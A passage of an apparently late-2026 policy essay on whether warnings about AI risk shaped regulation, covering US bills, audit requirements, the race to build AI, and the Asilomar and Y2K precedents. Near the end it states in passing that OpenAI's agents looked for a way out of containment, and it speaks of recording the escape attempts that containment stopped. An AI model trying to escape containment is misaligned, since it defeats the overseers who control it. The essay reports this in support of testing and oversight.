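Gage also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since a voter may have several major reasons and the poll combined AI with data centres. Voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, and their complaints about data centres often concern electricity bills. The election made strong AI laws more likely, but little of the result can be credited to warnings about losing control of AI.

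By early December Congress had three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, is the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI firms and allow CAISI to limit how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei and the employees had asked for. Most of it would take 18 months to come into force. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

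The election influenced the revised FRONTIER Act more than any warning did. The July version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but the December version would not, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A November article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, explains that the act would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. None of these bills had become law by early December.

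### What the measures ask engineers to do

Huang wanted more testing, supported outside auditors and signed the accord for Nvidia. Most measures that followed warnings would require the kind of work he recommends.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Testing or auditing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly outside audits |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State laws | No compulsory outside audit |
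| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal checks and an outside auditor |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | Government tests of models' ability to do AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification, and approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests by government evaluators inside firms |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Mainly a ban, though someone must test for the forbidden traits |

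Warnings and engineering look like complements in this respect, because the warnings created demand for tests. Five of the accord's six signatories had already promised outside testing in 2023, yet three years later the White House was asking them to hire auditors. This is evidence against a reply Huang could make, that firms would have done the testing anyway. The remedies he lists are also much weaker than a government power to block a release, which the three December proposals include.

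Policy also depends on safety engineering. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and finds that the framework's evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not exist yet. A legislature can order an audit, but the auditor will learn little unless engineers have worked out what to measure.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a redacted version of each yearly audit, and would require a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Under the accord, by contrast, the auditors report to a committee of the firm's board, and nobody has promised to make the results public.

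### Whether warnings speed up the race

Some critics think warnings have made the danger worse. A warning that a technology could overpower humanity also implies that it is extremely powerful, and ambitious people may pay more attention to the power than to the danger.

Fear of AI helped to create at least two of the firms now racing each other. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that emerged in their later lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because of concerns about safety. Altman has also credited Yudkowsky, one of the gloomiest forecasters, with getting many people interested in building very capable AI and with helping DeepMind to find funding.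 Nobody knows how much this sped up AI development, since cheaper computing power and the money to be made would have drawn in others.

Warnings have not put investors off either. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning is not an advertisement, but it shows that a company can easily combine warnings of catastrophe with a pitch to investors.

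Governments can draw the same conclusion as founders. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American leadership in AI as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as dangerous. But Trump did not need Amodei's warnings to reach this view. In the post where he dismissed the danger as a hoax, he also predicted that AI and data centres would drive the greatest economic development in history.

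A warning's effect on policy probably depends on its type. A forecast that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world gives every government a reason to hurry, while a proposal for all the leading firms to slow down together gives governments a reason to talk. Disclosures are somewhere in between, since AISI's report on Zero Energy helped network defenders but also showed foreign governments how such a model could help their spies.

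The other charge is that fear concentrates the industry. Petti, in *Reason*, points to *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by people who work on AI safety. In the happier one, the US government forces all the laboratories to merge under presidential control. Its authors meant this as a prediction, not a recommendation, but it is fair to ask where they expect their warnings to lead.

The government's review framework is stronger evidence because it exists. The White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but declined to publish it, so small firms can't easily prepare for a test whose rules only their larger rivals have read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' claim that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked Trump to release the framework (ARI,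 2026).

Safety rules do not have to work this way. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a permanent outside verifier only for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI. The administration chose the secrecy, and several of the people calling for safety rules objected to it.

### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies it quickly. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some researchers worried that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people.

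In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that they had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause.

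About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, the following February. They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier, and a few experiments remained off limits. Physical containment included sealed cabinets and laboratories with lower air pressure than the corridor outside. The biologist Sydney Brenner also argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his team in Alabama spent more than a year breeding a strain that needed nutrients it would not find in a human gut.

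The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The evidence that the warning changed policy is about as strong as such evidence gets, because the letter called for a pause, a meeting and guidelines, and all three followed within two years. No accident or election can explain them. The warning also led engineers to work on containment that few laboratories had wanted before.

NIH scientists then tested the danger by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as such results came in. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg wrote that he knew of no harm to public health from any of this research. The original warning was modest, the pause lasted only months for most of the work, and nobody could have known in 1974 whether the research was dangerous,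 though Huang might still call the warning a false alarm.

Pausing recombinant DNA research was much easier than pausing AI would be, because most of the scientists worked in universities, where a delay lost them time but not billions of dollars, and a single funder could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Berg thought that agreement would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. Bacteria also don't look for a way out of the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents did look for a way out. AI firms could still match their precautions to the level of risk, as the biologists did, and several already do so to some extent by tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

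Asilomar is also a precedent for people who distrust self-regulation. The participants discussed accidents and mostly left out weapons and ethics. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had not been consulted, temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Congress considered several bills over the next two years and passed none, partly because scientists argued that the guidelines were enough.

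### The year 2000 problem

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. A program that calculated age by subtracting the birth year from the current year would correctly find in 1999 that someone born in 1940 was 59, but in 2000 it would subtract 40 from 00 and get minus 40. Such mistakes could stop a pension or reject a payment, and banks, airlines and power companies relied on old programs full of them.

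Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about the Year 2000 problem in print in 1971. Peter de Jager's article *Doomsday 2000* reached a wider audience of computer managers in 1993, but large-scale repairs began only in the second half of the decade. The warnings were correct, but for twenty years they had almost no effect because each manager could leave the expense to a successor. As the deadline approached, managers could no longer do this.

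Governments then used both disclosure and engineering. American regulators made listed companies tell investors how ready they were. In 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited the legal risk for firms that shared in good faith what they knew about the problem. It also temporarily exempted them from competition law when they worked together on repairs, but not if they fixed prices or divided up markets. The waiver Amodei requested for safety discussions therefore has a fairly narrow precedent.

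The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and government would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K bug, and worldwide estimates were several times that. 1 January 2000 passed quietly, though there were some failures. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield got women's ages wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results in a test for Down's syndrome. But no power grid collapsed, and many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm.

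Y2K would have passed quietly whether the repairs worked or there had been little to repair. Telling which was true requires looking at people who did not prepare. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin noted that countries and small businesses that had spent very little also had few problems, and concluded that much of the money was wasted. His argument is serious but probably goes too far, because those countries relied less on computers and many of them used software that its makers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Most likely, the danger was real, fixing the most important systems was worthwhile, and some organisations replaced equipment they could have repaired after the date change.

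AI differs from the year 2000 problem in ways that mostly make warnings harder to judge. Everyone knew the date of that problem and how the fault worked. An engineer could set a computer's clock forward to see what happened, and the owner of a faulty program could usually repair it. None of this is true of Hinton's forecast. The encryption warning of December 2026 is much closer to the year 2000 problem, since the remedy is known and each organisation has to apply it to its own systems. If the change goes smoothly, some people will no doubt say it was unnecessary.

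Engineers can make that argument easier to settle by keeping records. A bank that found 400 date errors in 1998 and noted which would have stopped payments had evidence that the warning was justified, even though nothing went wrong. An AI firm can likewise record which escape attempts its containment stopped and what the agents were trying to reach.
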